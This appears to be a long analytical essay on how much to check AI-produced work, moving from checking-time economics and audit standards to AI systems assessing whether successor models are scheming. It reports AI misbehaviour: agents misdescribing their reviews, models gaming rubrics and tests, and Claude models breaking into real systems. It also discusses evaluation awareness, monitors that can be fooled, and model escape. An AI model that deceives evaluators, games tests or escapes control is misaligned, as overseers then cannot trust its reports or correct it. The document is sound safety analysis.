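1. The padded report applies "verified" to the whole memo. The plain one tells the director which part nobody can verify.
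2. Both agents may have checked the figures, but only the second gives the director a way to repeat the check.
3. The padded report confirms that the quotations exist. The plain one also reveals that they are unrepresentative, which a word-for-word check would miss.
4. Six citations could all be irrelevant or one-sided. The attached passages deal with the first problem, and the admission warns the director about the second.
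5. The padded report fills this line with something the director can see at a glance. The plain one names two omissions that could overturn the recommendation.
6. "Evidence-based" is praise. The plain report identifies the evidence and the assumption needed to apply it to this city.
7. The padded report could truthfully tick this box after a moment's thought. The plain one shows a choice between two goals, which the director may want to make differently.
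8. Nobody can tell what the 95% refers to. The plain report directs the reader's limited time to the fact most likely to change the decision.

The plain report also shows that the memo isn't ready, so the director should send it back with lines 3 and 5 as instructions. An agent that can write those lines should usually fix the memo before delivering it.

A plainly written report can still be false. Many of the agents in OverclaimBench falsely described the scope of their reviews, so someone should compare lines 2 to 4 with the agent's log. It is also uncertain how much this format would help real readers. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), most research on overreliance has used multiple-choice decisions with right and wrong answers, and drafting is a different kind of work.

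### When "this cannot be verified" becomes an excuse

An agent that is allowed to declare part of its work unverifiable can easily use that label to avoid checking it, as a human adviser could. For example, it could label the number of drivers unverifiable even though one call to the bus depot would settle it.

Published research has a comparable gap. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that carry out scientific research. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but had released the execution traces or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Developers can be asked to release seeds even when it is hard to judge whether a discovery matters.

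In their survey, they record a missing disclosure as missing instead of guessing what the developers did. They also include a checklist that links each disclosure to the failure it guards against and the minimum evidence a reviewer should accept. An exemption from proof for judgement work needs similar minimum standards of evidence.

| What the writer still owes | What would count | What would not |
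|---|---|---|
| Support for every fact and calculation | The source passage or the working | "Figures verified" |
| The reason no direct check exists | "We cannot observe how passengers respond until fares end" | "This is a judgement call" |
| The nearest available check | Results from cities of similar size and crowding | No attempt, because no test is perfect |
| The assumption that matters most | "There are enough drivers for January" | "Circumstances may change" |
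| The best case for another option | A paragraph its supporters would accept | An option nobody wants |
| Something to score later | A probability, an event and a date | "Passenger numbers should improve" |

The standard in the first row should be strict. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) proposes omitting from the output any number that nobody can trace to a calculation. That rule is for financial work, but it also suits a policy memo, as long as a citation is enough for figures quoted from a source.

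The exemption from proof should cover one claim at a time. A writer who can't prove that free buses are a good idea can still prove what they would cost. If the director finds an easy way to check something the writer called unverifiable, that should count against the work, just as a wrong figure would. Admitting a real gap should not count against it, because penalizing the admission would teach writers to hide gaps.

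The director is also free to reject the memo because the case for more buses looks stronger. That is a good enough reason, even though nobody can prove it either.

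## How much checking do the stakes justify?

Someone who receives AI work can ignore it, use it as it is, or check it first. Checking only helps if it might change whether they use the work, so it wastes time when the work is almost certainly sound or almost certainly bad. Between those extremes, whether checking is worthwhile depends on how much time and money it takes and on the stakes, meaning the loss if a defect goes unnoticed.

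### Ignore, trust or verify

*AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) sets out this choice for readers of scientific papers. Let p be the probability that the work is sound, V the value of using sound work, and D the damage from using defective work. Assume for now that the check is always accurate.

| Choice | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Ignore the work | 0 |
| Trust it | p × V − (1 − p) × D |
| Verify it, and use it only if it is sound | p × V − cost of the check |

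Verifying beats ignoring when p × V is more than the check costs, and it beats trusting when (1 − p) × D is more than the check costs. It is therefore the best choice when:

cost ÷ V < p < 1 − cost ÷ D

The report described earlier is worth £1,000 to a company if it is sound and costs the company £3,000 if it is defective.

| Cost of the check | Ignore if p is | Verify if p is | Trust if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
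| £150 | Below 15% | 15% to 95% | Above 95% |
| £600 | Below 60% | 60% to 80% | Above 80% |
| £750 or more | Below 75% | Never | Above 75% |

If the check costs more than V × D ÷ (V + D), which is £750 here, verifying is not the best choice at any value of p. The decision then depends only on whether p is above 75%. The reader has to estimate p from other evidence, such as the author's record or, for a report that has passed a spot check, Bańka and Chudziak's Predictive Value of Pass.

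In Kuhle's model, checking a paper uses time the reader could have spent on something else. When AI makes papers easier to write, more of them compete for the same readers, so readers give up more by checking any one of them, even if the check takes no longer. They then check a narrower range of authors, because they stop looking at unknown ones and stop checking established ones. The range would widen again if AI reduced the time needed for checking faster than it reduced the effort of writing.

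Relying on reputation has its own problems. Kuhle cites an experiment in which referees judged a paper by a Nobel laureate and a junior co-author. When the paper named only the laureate, 23% of referees recommended rejection, compared with 65% when it named only the junior author and 48% when it named no author.

### How long to keep checking

A manager who decides to check still has to decide when to stop. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, adapts a model from wartime research on searching for targets. An AI draft contains a serious defect with probability q. If there is one, the checker takes k minutes on average to find it, and the chance of finding it within t minutes is:

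1 − e^(−t/k)

The early minutes are therefore the most productive. Checking for k minutes finds 63% of defects, and another k minutes finds 63% of those that remain. A defect costs R minutes to repair if the checker finds it and c minutes if it escapes, so finding one saves c − R. The expected total time is:

t + q × (chance of finding × R + chance of missing × c)

After t minutes, one more minute of checking saves, on average:

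(q × (c − R) ÷ k) × e^(−t/k)

It makes sense to continue while this is more than the one minute it costs. Setting it equal to 1 and solving for t gives the best time to stop:

t = k × ln(q × (c − R) ÷ k)

If even the first minute of checking saves less than a minute, the checker shouldn't start. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if q is greater than k ÷ (c − R).

Suppose k is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes, and one draft in ten is defective.

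| Cost of an escaped defect | Error rate above which checking pays | Best checking time | Drafts with an escaped defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 10% | None | 10% |
| 600 minutes | 0.85% | 12 minutes | 0.85% |
| 6,000 minutes | 0.08% | 24 minutes | 0.08% |

If a defect would waste 60 minutes, checking isn't worthwhile, because even the first minute of it saves only about a minute on average. If the defect would waste ten hours, the best checking time is 12 minutes. At 100 hours, it rises only to about 24 minutes, because the checker has probably found any defect in the first 12.

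The second and fourth columns match whenever checking is worthwhile, so a better model can save checking time without improving quality. Suppose the model makes errors in 3% of drafts instead of 10%, and a defect still wastes 600 minutes. The best checking time falls from 12 minutes to 6, but the share of drafts with an escaped defect stays at 0.85%. Quality improves only once the model's error rate falls below 0.85%, when a sensible checker stops checking altogether.

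Making defects easier to find improves quality. If the agent attached the source passage for each figure and this halved k to 2.5 minutes, the checker would need about 8 minutes instead of 12, and the share of defects missed would also halve.

The model assumes that a draft has at most one serious defect, that repairs always work, and that the checker raises no false alarms. When Lijo tried different search patterns, the logarithm no longer gave the best time. When the checker stopped at the first defect found, the escape rate was no longer quite constant, falling from 0.84% with 2% of drafts defective to 0.60% with 30% defective.

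### The cost of too much trust

The checker also has to know the error rate. Suppose the manager believes 1% of drafts are defective when 10% are. The manager then checks for less than a minute and saves about 12 minutes of checking and repair on each draft. But ten times as many defects get through undetected, and after counting the harm they do, the manager is about 34 minutes worse off per draft.

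The opposite mistake loses much less time. A manager who believes the error rate is ten times higher than it is spends too long checking, but the net loss is only about 7 minutes per draft. In general, underestimating the error rate by a factor of m loses k × (m − 1 − ln m) minutes, as long as the manager still does some checking. Someone who is unsure of the error rate should therefore guess high.

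Lijo tested this on AI reviewers. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted short briefs containing nine figures from companies' financial filings, and Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the briefs and could look up one line of the accounts at a time. Lijo told it to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600. Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes, which was better than checking none if more than 4.5% of the briefs (27 ÷ 600) contained an error.

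When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it looked up nothing or all nine figures. It checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews at an error rate of 2%, and everything in every review at rates of 10% or more. The formula predicts a gradual increase, and a partial check would have been useful, since a single lookup caught 32% of the planted errors.

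Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of drafts were defective, when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer checked about seven fewer figures per brief than when it was given the true rate, and the share of briefs in which a wrong figure reached the client rose from zero to 22.5%. Using the stated time values, the reduced checking saved about 21 minutes per brief but lost 135 minutes to these errors. The reviewer still corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed it, so it had not become worse at recognising errors.

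Warning reviewers to treat the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified but did not check anything.

This was a small experiment with planted errors and one reviewing model, whose instructions stated the costs. People may respond differently, as may a model that has to work out the costs itself. Still, the results suggest that anyone who gives an AI reviewer a reassuring figure about the drafter should be sure the figure is right.

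### Earning the right to stop

When an undetected defect wastes 600 minutes, the manager can stop checking only if fewer than 0.85% of drafts are defective. Even 100 defect-free drafts in a row are weak evidence that the rate is this low, because a 1% defect rate would produce such a run about 37% of the time.

To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, the manager needs 352 clean audits in a row, all on the same kind of task. Dividing 3 by the highest acceptable error rate gives a quick estimate of the number needed. When a defect wastes 6,000 minutes, that number is about 3,600.

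Using audits to justify skipping a review is more practical when the stakes are lower. In Lijo's experiment, about 67 clean briefs would have been enough. Haiku made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so the review was probably unnecessary at those prices, though this could be known only from the audits.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that people match their oversight of agents to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action, and relax approval requirements only as an agent demonstrates its reliability. This works if someone can tell which past actions were sound. A manager can audit 352 briefs against company accounts, but has no similar way to confirm that 352 board recommendations were sound.

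### When a check can find only some defects

Lijo's model assumes that a checker who keeps going will eventually find any defect. That may be nearly true for wrong figures, but someone could compare the bus memo with its sources all week without learning that the city is short of drivers.

Lijo does not cover this case, but the model is easy to extend. Suppose the check can find only a share a of serious defects, however long it lasts. The chance of finding a defect within t minutes becomes a × (1 − e^(−t/k)), and the same steps as before give:

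t = k × ln(q × a × (c − R) ÷ k)

If the checker stops at that point, the share of drafts with an escaped defect is:

q × (1 − a) + k ÷ (c − R)

The first part is the defects that this check can never find, however much time is spent on it. The next table keeps k at 5 minutes, R at 10 minutes and q at 10%. The last column is the total for checking, repairs and escaped defects.

| Cost of an escaped defect | Share the check can find | Best checking time | Drafts with an escaped defect | Expected cost per draft |
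|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 minutes | All | 12 minutes | 0.85% | 18 minutes |
| 600 minutes | 40% | 8 minutes | 6.8% | 49 minutes |
| 6,000 minutes | All | 24 minutes | 0.08% | 30 minutes |
| 6,000 minutes | 40% | 19 minutes | 6.1% | 385 minutes |

The check that finds fewer defects is also worth less time, even though it lets more of them through. When important work is hard to judge, people naturally do the opposite and demand more of whatever checks are available. When a is 0.4, raising the stakes tenfold justifies another 11 minutes of checking, but this lowers the share of defective drafts only from 6.8% to 6.1%.

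A different kind of check can be worth far more. If a call to the bus depot let the director find 70% of defects instead of 40%, the expected loss at the higher stakes would fall from 385 minutes to about 208, so the call would be worth making even if it took more than two hours. Even that check may not be enough when the harm is irreversible.

The value of a is usually a guess for judgement work, so these figures are a better guide to the general pattern than to exact amounts. Kuhle's thresholds change in the same way. If the £150 check catches only 40% of defective reports, it is the best choice when p is between about 70% and 88%, instead of between 15% and 95%. At that catch rate, verifying is never best if the check costs more than £300, down from £750.

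### Work that costs too much to verify

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call a task economically unverifiable when verifying the result would cost more than the verification budget, which is the most anyone would pay for that safety. They model the cost as:

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth is known ÷ expert's experience

Verification time ranges from milliseconds for an error that stops a program from compiling to years for an investment in a start-up. This measure includes the whole wait because the person who approved the work remains responsible for it until the outcome is clear. Experienced experts can often foresee the outcome sooner, but they also charge more. If an expert has twice the experience and three times the wage, verification costs 50% more.

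The most worrying tasks in Catalini and colleagues' model are cheap for an AI to do but too expensive for people to verify. They call this the "Runaway Risk Zone" because firms have a reason to use the AI anyway.

The formula assigns a high cost both to tedious work, such as auditing 4,000 invoices, and to the decision about the regional office. But better tools could bring only the tedious work within the budget.

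Whether a task is economically unverifiable also depends on the stakes. In the example above, if the company already thinks the report is 90% likely to be sound, a perfect check is worth at most £300, the average loss it would prevent. A check that catches only 40% of defects is worth at most £120. A £200 expert review would therefore be worth buying if it caught every defect, but not if it caught only 40%. If a defective report could cost the company £30,000, ignoring the report would be better than trusting it unchecked, and a check would be worth buying only if it made the report safe enough to use. A perfect check would do that and be worth up to £900, but a check that caught only 40% of defects would not.

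### How regulated industries match checking to the stakes

Several industries have long required more checking where a failure would do more harm. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a safety assessment assigns each piece of aircraft software a level based on how severe the effects of a failure would be. The developer should then meet every objective for that level and produce evidence that it has.

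Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing such software, lists how many objectives apply at each level and how many of those require independent verification.

| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |

Moving from level C to level A adds only nine objectives but raises the number that require independent checking by 25. As the stakes rise, the main change is who does the checking. Independent checking suits judgement work well, since a second reader may notice a fault that the first would miss however long they looked.

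The PCAOB's *AS 2105* (2010), a standard for audits of American public companies, tells financial auditors to set in advance the dollar amount at which an error would matter to a reasonable investor. They then look for errors below that amount, because several small ones, if missed or left uncorrected, can add up to one that matters. They also set lower amounts for sensitive items, such as deals involving a conflict of interest.

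The standard acknowledges that this approach leaves out errors that matter because of what they concern rather than their size, and that designing audit procedures to look for them is ordinarily not practical. The bus memo's faults are mostly of this kind, since a misleading emphasis can't be measured as an amount.

The FDA's nonbinding guidance *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (current version February 2026) covers software, including AI tools, that manufacturers use to make medical devices. It classes a software function as a high process risk if its failure could foreseeably lead to a quality problem that compromises safety. These functions generally call for more rigorous testing and more evidence. For the rest, a manufacturer may need only informal testing, or sometimes just an assessment of the supplier.

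FDA guidance also discourages manufacturers from recording more evidence than the risk requires, and it recommends system logs over screenshots and paper copies.

One of its examples is software that automatically orders and delivers materials to a production line. The software is not a high process risk if a qualified person checks the materials before anyone uses them, but it is if the software does that check as well. The ordering feature may be just as reliable in both cases, but in the second nobody would catch its mistakes.

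All three schemes grade work mainly by the consequences of a failure, and much less by its likelihood. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider foreseeable failures, even unlikely ones. Grading this way is less efficient than Lijo's formula if the error rate is known, but safer if it isn't. The schemes also apply to software and accounts, which someone can check against requirements or rules. Many managers lack that advantage, and more testing at a higher level would do little for a recommendation with no such standard.

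### Small defects in large numbers

People can underestimate the stakes when each instance of a mistake seems too small to matter. Suppose an agent writes a letter that a city sends to 10,000 people, and a wrong phone number would waste 2 minutes of each person's time. Every copy would have the same mistake, so missing it would waste 20,000 minutes in total. With the earlier values for the other numbers, the formula gives about 30 minutes of checking before the city sends the letters, even though saving one person 2 minutes wouldn't justify a check.

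If an agent writes 10,000 separate drafts and makes unrelated mistakes in a tenth of them, and each mistake wastes 60 minutes, the total loss is 1,000 hours. Checking a draft still takes as much time as it saves on average, so checking them all would save nothing. But reading a sample to find out why the agent makes these mistakes could save a great deal of time, because one change to its instructions might prevent hundreds of them.

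The right unit to check is therefore whatever a single mistake can affect. For a letter template, that is the whole mailing.

### When someone else pays

Lijo counts all the time lost to an escaped defect, but notes that the person who loses it is often not the person who did the checking. Suppose a defect takes up 600 minutes, only 60 of which are the checker's. With the earlier numbers, the checker's best choice is to do no checking, although 12 minutes of checking would be best for everyone. The checker breaks even, and the expected total time per draft rises from 18 minutes to 60.

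*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a similar conflict between a worker and an employer. The worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the result. In the model, a tiny difference in how well two workers spot errors can lead one to check the AI's work and the other not to. Access to AI can leave the employer worse off even when every worker behaves rationally and judges the AI's ability correctly. Better AI can worsen this problem with some workers, because it gives them more reason to stop checking.

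The losses can also fall outside the firm. Catalini and colleagues call unverified AI output a "Trojan Horse" externality because the firm using it keeps the gains while other people bear much of the risk. They recommend liability rules that make firms pay for the harm. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI* that Catalini expects some firms to profit by taking responsibility for AI output.

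Getting every firm to verify more may not be enough. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which AI agents divert some computing capacity from useful work to things like passing a test without solving the problem. The more they divert, the higher the risk of a loss that hits every firm, but each firm treats that risk as beyond its control.

If all firms spend more on verification, their agents do more useful work, which raises demand for labour and pushes up wages. Higher wages make useful work less profitable, and since the agents in Pinter's model care partly about profit, they resume some of the diversion. People may end up no better off. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can help, because it reduces diversion without sacrificing useful work. This result is theoretical and depends on agents responding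 to profits as Pinter assumes.

A manager can apply the point more simply by asking whom a mistake would hurt. Most mistakes in the bus memo would hurt passengers, so the director should count their waiting time as part of the stakes, as well as the embarrassment of reversing the policy.

### Stakes that turn out to be higher

Managers can also misjudge the stakes, and Lijo's calculation for a mistaken error rate works here too. If a manager thinks a defect wastes 600 minutes and it really wastes 6,000, checking for 12 minutes instead of 24 loses about 34 minutes per draft, net. The opposite mistake loses about 7 minutes. When the stakes are uncertain, it is again better to guess high.

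Sometimes it is easier to calculate a break-even point than to estimate what an error would cost. Lijo divides the time AI saves by the increase in the share of work with an escaped defect, which gives the loss per defect at which using AI stops being worthwhile. In one experiment, management consultants worked on a problem that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4, now an old model, handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often, so using AI was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to put right. A manager may not know exactly what a wrong answer would cost a client, but can probably tell whether it is more than 47 minutes of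 a consultant's time.

The stakes can also rise after the check is over. Under aviation guidance, software built for a less critical function is not automatically acceptable for a more critical one. Developers also have to analyse what a change to approved software would affect, and what they would need to verify again, before they make it. Auditors have to reconsider their limits when new information changes what would matter to investors.

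People can repurpose an AI draft much more easily than aircraft software. A director might ask for a rough memo on free buses to start a discussion, and reasonably spend only two minutes checking it because colleagues will argue about it anyway. If a colleague then pastes the memo's figures into a budget, they skip the discussion that justified such a light check. The same thing happened with the Boeing 787's battery, where each organisation relied on an assessment another had already made.

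The director can reduce this risk by writing on the memo what it is for and how much it has been checked, for example, "For discussion only. Nobody has checked the ridership forecast." Anyone who wants to use it for the budget then knows what they still have to check.

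## What if the stakes are high and no check is good enough?

When a check can find only some kinds of defect, higher stakes justify more checking, but the extra time soon stops helping. However long the checker continues, the average loss never falls below:

chance of a defect × share of defects the check can't find × harm from a defect

If one job in ten is defective and the check can't find 60% of defects, the expected loss per job from undetected defects is 6% of the harm a defect does. That is £60 if a defect does £1,000 of harm, and £6 million if it does £100 million. Spending longer on the same check doesn't reduce this loss, so anyone facing an expected loss of £6 million has to reduce the defect rate, the share of defects the check can't find, or the harm a defect does, or else not go ahead.

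### AI systems that assess their successors

Using AI to judge whether the next AI system is safe combines very high stakes with very weak checks. AI agents already do parts of safety research, such as building test environments and monitoring what other models write. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan to give them much more of it.

Under the plan, copies of the current model work with human researchers to study the next one. They combine their findings into a safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is not scheming, or strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If the probability is high enough, the company deploys the new model, which then helps to assess the one after it, with people doing less of the work each time.

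Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if the first model is not scheming and no agent sabotages the research.

Their argument starts from the problem that nobody can safely give the new model a chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so researchers have to judge it from proxies such as honesty tests and readings of its internal activity.

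The pieces of evidence are also not independent. The agents share training data and often weights (the numbers set during training), the human reviewers share biases, and the studies share methods and assumptions. Even if each study is sound, the conclusion drawn from all of them can therefore be overconfident.

The third step concerns the mistakes that survive review. Training rewards research that human judges approve of, so it tends to remove the mistakes those judges notice and leave the rest. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. Bowkis and colleagues describe an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", from which the model under test can learn that it is being tested. Agents will produce more research than people can read closely, and some of it may eventually rest on arguments people can't follow. If agents also design the safety measures, a flaw in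 one will spread to all the later work that tries to score well on it.

Finally, the correction may come too late. Physicists could believe in the aether for decades without much harm before an experiment showed they were wrong. But if a company deploys a model because a safety assessment was too optimistic, the first clear sign of the mistake could be the catastrophe the assessment was meant to rule out.

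### Ten studies that agree

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is not scheming, and all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Some made-up numbers show how much relying on the same theory can matter.

Suppose the chance that the model is scheming is 20% before anyone studies it. Ten studies are then run, each of which always clears a safe model and clears a scheming model half the time. If the studies are independent, a scheming model passes all ten with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Ten clear results then reduce the chance of scheming from 20% to about 0.02%.

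Now suppose all ten studies assume that the model can't tell when someone is testing it, and there is a 10% chance that this is wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming model behaves well in every study. The probability that a scheming model passes n studies is then:

m = 0.9 × (1/2)ⁿ + 0.1

By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model with n clear results is scheming is:

0.2 × m ÷ (0.2 × m + 0.8)

| Studies, all clear | Chance of scheming if they are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the assumption |
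|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 2.4% |

Someone who treats the ten studies as independent will report a risk about 100 times too low, even if every study describes its own results accurately. Another 90 studies of the same kind would barely reduce the risk, but one piece of work that cut the doubt about the assumption from 10% to 5% would bring the risk after ten studies down to about 1.3%.

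That is only possible if someone knows what the shared assumption is. A technique shared by two papers is easy to spot, but other links are harder to see, and three papers can be jointly dependent even when no two of them are. A new ability in the model can also undermine many studies at once. An agent could pick out a few key papers to make the evidence easier to combine, but the result would then depend on which papers it chose. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and safety engineering, such as diagrams that map which findings depend on which, but these help only with dependencies somebody has thought of.

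### How strong are the premises?

Researchers must rely on proxies almost as a matter of logic, at least for catastrophic behaviour. How badly the proxies mislead is an empirical question that nobody has answered well. One known problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test. METR (2026) raised it when reviewing an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic lists it among the limitations of its latest assessment.

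The evidence for correlated mistakes is better, because ten attempts by the same model often produced the same wrong value. But those tasks were in banking, law and consulting, and the problem could be better or worse in safety research.

The evidence that errors gather where reviewers miss them is relevant but limited. The small medical model described earlier learned to satisfy its rubric while its answers got worse, but the judge was an AI. Greenblatt observed that cheating runs tended to look better, but this was one person's experience with older models. Bowkis and colleagues say only that AI-written safety research could contain more errors than human research. A direct comparison would be hard because it would have to include the errors reviewers miss.

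Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a mild case of late correction. During security tests, Claude models broke into real companies' systems. They had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, the company noticed that its search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

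Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged, and found no other case as severe. The company took about seven months to learn of one break-in, and it then told those affected. The second search is reassuring unless Claude tends to overlook in transcripts the same things it gets wrong in tests.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models write out what they intend or deceive people clumsily. Their argument is mostly about later systems, and they note that people disagree about how dangerous those systems would be.

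### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the risks from its own models. It covered Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model known only as Model 2. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

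Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims. The first is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan or do harm undetected. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of the others fail too. The ten studies also depended on a shared assumption, but here the company has named it. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but objects that the evidence comes from tests, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test and hold back.

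The document includes Claude's review of the assessment. Mowshowitz reports that in it, Claude raised a concern about whether training had shaped the models to do well on the alignment measures.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples in the unpublished version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

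METR's review was fairly lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the assessment as a source. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic was checking it.

In the formula, limited capabilities reduce the harm a misaligned model could do. They don't make misalignment less likely or easier to find, so they are reassuring only while they last. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not establish an upper bound on what the model could do. In November, the title of a METR update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), also described these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Also in November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*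 (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's fullest public reply to METR concerns a different study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A British parliamentary committee asked why. White (2026) replied for the company in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The letter does not address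 the October complaint that the evidence on misalignment was inadequate.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that an outside reviewer on these terms can do much, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that the company can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The October review was frank, which counts against the idea that METR only tells Anthropic what it wants to hear. But Gyges has a point about authority, because the company can carry on even if METR calls its safety case inadequate.

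### What can people do instead?

Each of the main options works on a different part of the loss.

| Option | What it changes | Who favours it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the decision with accountable people | Who looks for problems, and who can refuse | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wants people to stay in the loop | They can't follow the evidence or can't say no |
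| Limit or stage the action | The harm | The Singapore Consensus, which ties oversight to reversibility | The defect stays hidden until the last stage |
| Train on checkable work and rely on generalisation | The chance of a defect | Some developers, including Amodei | The skill doesn't carry over |
| Break the judgement into parts | The share of defects a check can find | Supporters of AI debate | The parts are no easier, or nobody can put them back together |
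| Decline to proceed | Whether anyone takes the risk | Critics who object that Anthropic dropped a commitment to stop | Waiting does more harm, or someone else goes ahead |

**Accountable people.** A named person can ask what assumption all the evidence shares and refuse to approve the system until someone tests that assumption. But putting a person in charge doesn't improve the evidence, and Green's objection to human oversight applies here too. In September 2026 Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges replies that a bank, unlike an AI company that invites evaluators in, can't send its regulator away.

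Acting in stages limits the harm if the AI's work is wrong. A city unsure about free buses can end fares on one of its 40 routes for three months. If the memo was wrong, only one route gets crowded, and the city can bring the fares back. This works because crowding would show up during the trial. A trial might not expose a scheming model, which could behave well until it had more to gain from misbehaving.

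Some harms also can't be undone if they happen in the first stage. Anthropic separates reversible threats from irreversible ones, which include a model copying itself out of the company's control. Mowshowitz values closely monitored internal trials but is unconvinced that the company could reliably stop a future model from escaping. Using Model 2 only inside Anthropic limits how many people it can affect but does not rule out an escape.

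**Generalisation.** Developers could train agents on tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over to tasks without them. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2026 interview with Amodei for the suggestion that training on a widening range of mostly checkable tasks will achieve this, but they are sceptical. They argue that models write well because people can judge writing reliably enough to reward it, so good writing is not evidence that skill at mathematics spreads to harder judgements.

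They give an example of a misleading training task. A developer who wants an agent that designs good honesty tests might train it to predict the results of existing ones. If those tests don't measure honesty, the agent will become very good at predicting the results of bad tests.

One way to measure generalisation is to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels and calculate the "performance gap recovered":

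(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, the strong one scores 81% after learning from it, and the strong one would have scored 90% with correct answers, then the strong model has closed 21 points of a 30-point gap, or 0.7. AI agents already do research aimed at raising this fraction. But calculating it requires the correct answers, so a high value on checkable tasks helps with other tasks only if it carries over to them.

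Recent training results give reasons for caution. The medical model's rubric scores rose, but the overall quality of its answers did not. OpenAI tried to train one model to admit failure, but its GPT-5.6 models still misled users about file reviews. This is weaker evidence, since the later models may not have had the same training. Bowkis and colleagues report minimal progress on training agents for this kind of work, despite considerable effort.

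In a **debate**, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges. The hope is that any argument for a false answer contains a false step and that the opposing system will find it, so the judge has to assess only that step. Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors, helped propose the idea in 2018.

The closest recent evidence comes from methods described earlier. Comparing two reasoned cases made specialists much more accurate about scientific claims, but they had published literature that could settle those claims. AI judges sometimes abandoned correct verdicts because of one false sentence about an expert's view, and a debate judge would face much more persuasion.

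Bowkis and colleagues identify two further limits. First, some of the smaller questions will still be matters of judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to a new model. Splitting up the work helps only if those questions are easier than the original. Second, debate treats the conclusion as following logically from its parts, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another. A judge could rule correctly on each of the ten studies above and still underestimate the risk by a factor of 100.

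Both approaches can be tested on problems that are hard for non-experts but that experts can grade, or on finished research that the model has never seen. Bowkis and colleagues also propose an exercise in which one team uses an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them. This would at least show which kinds of error the second team misses.

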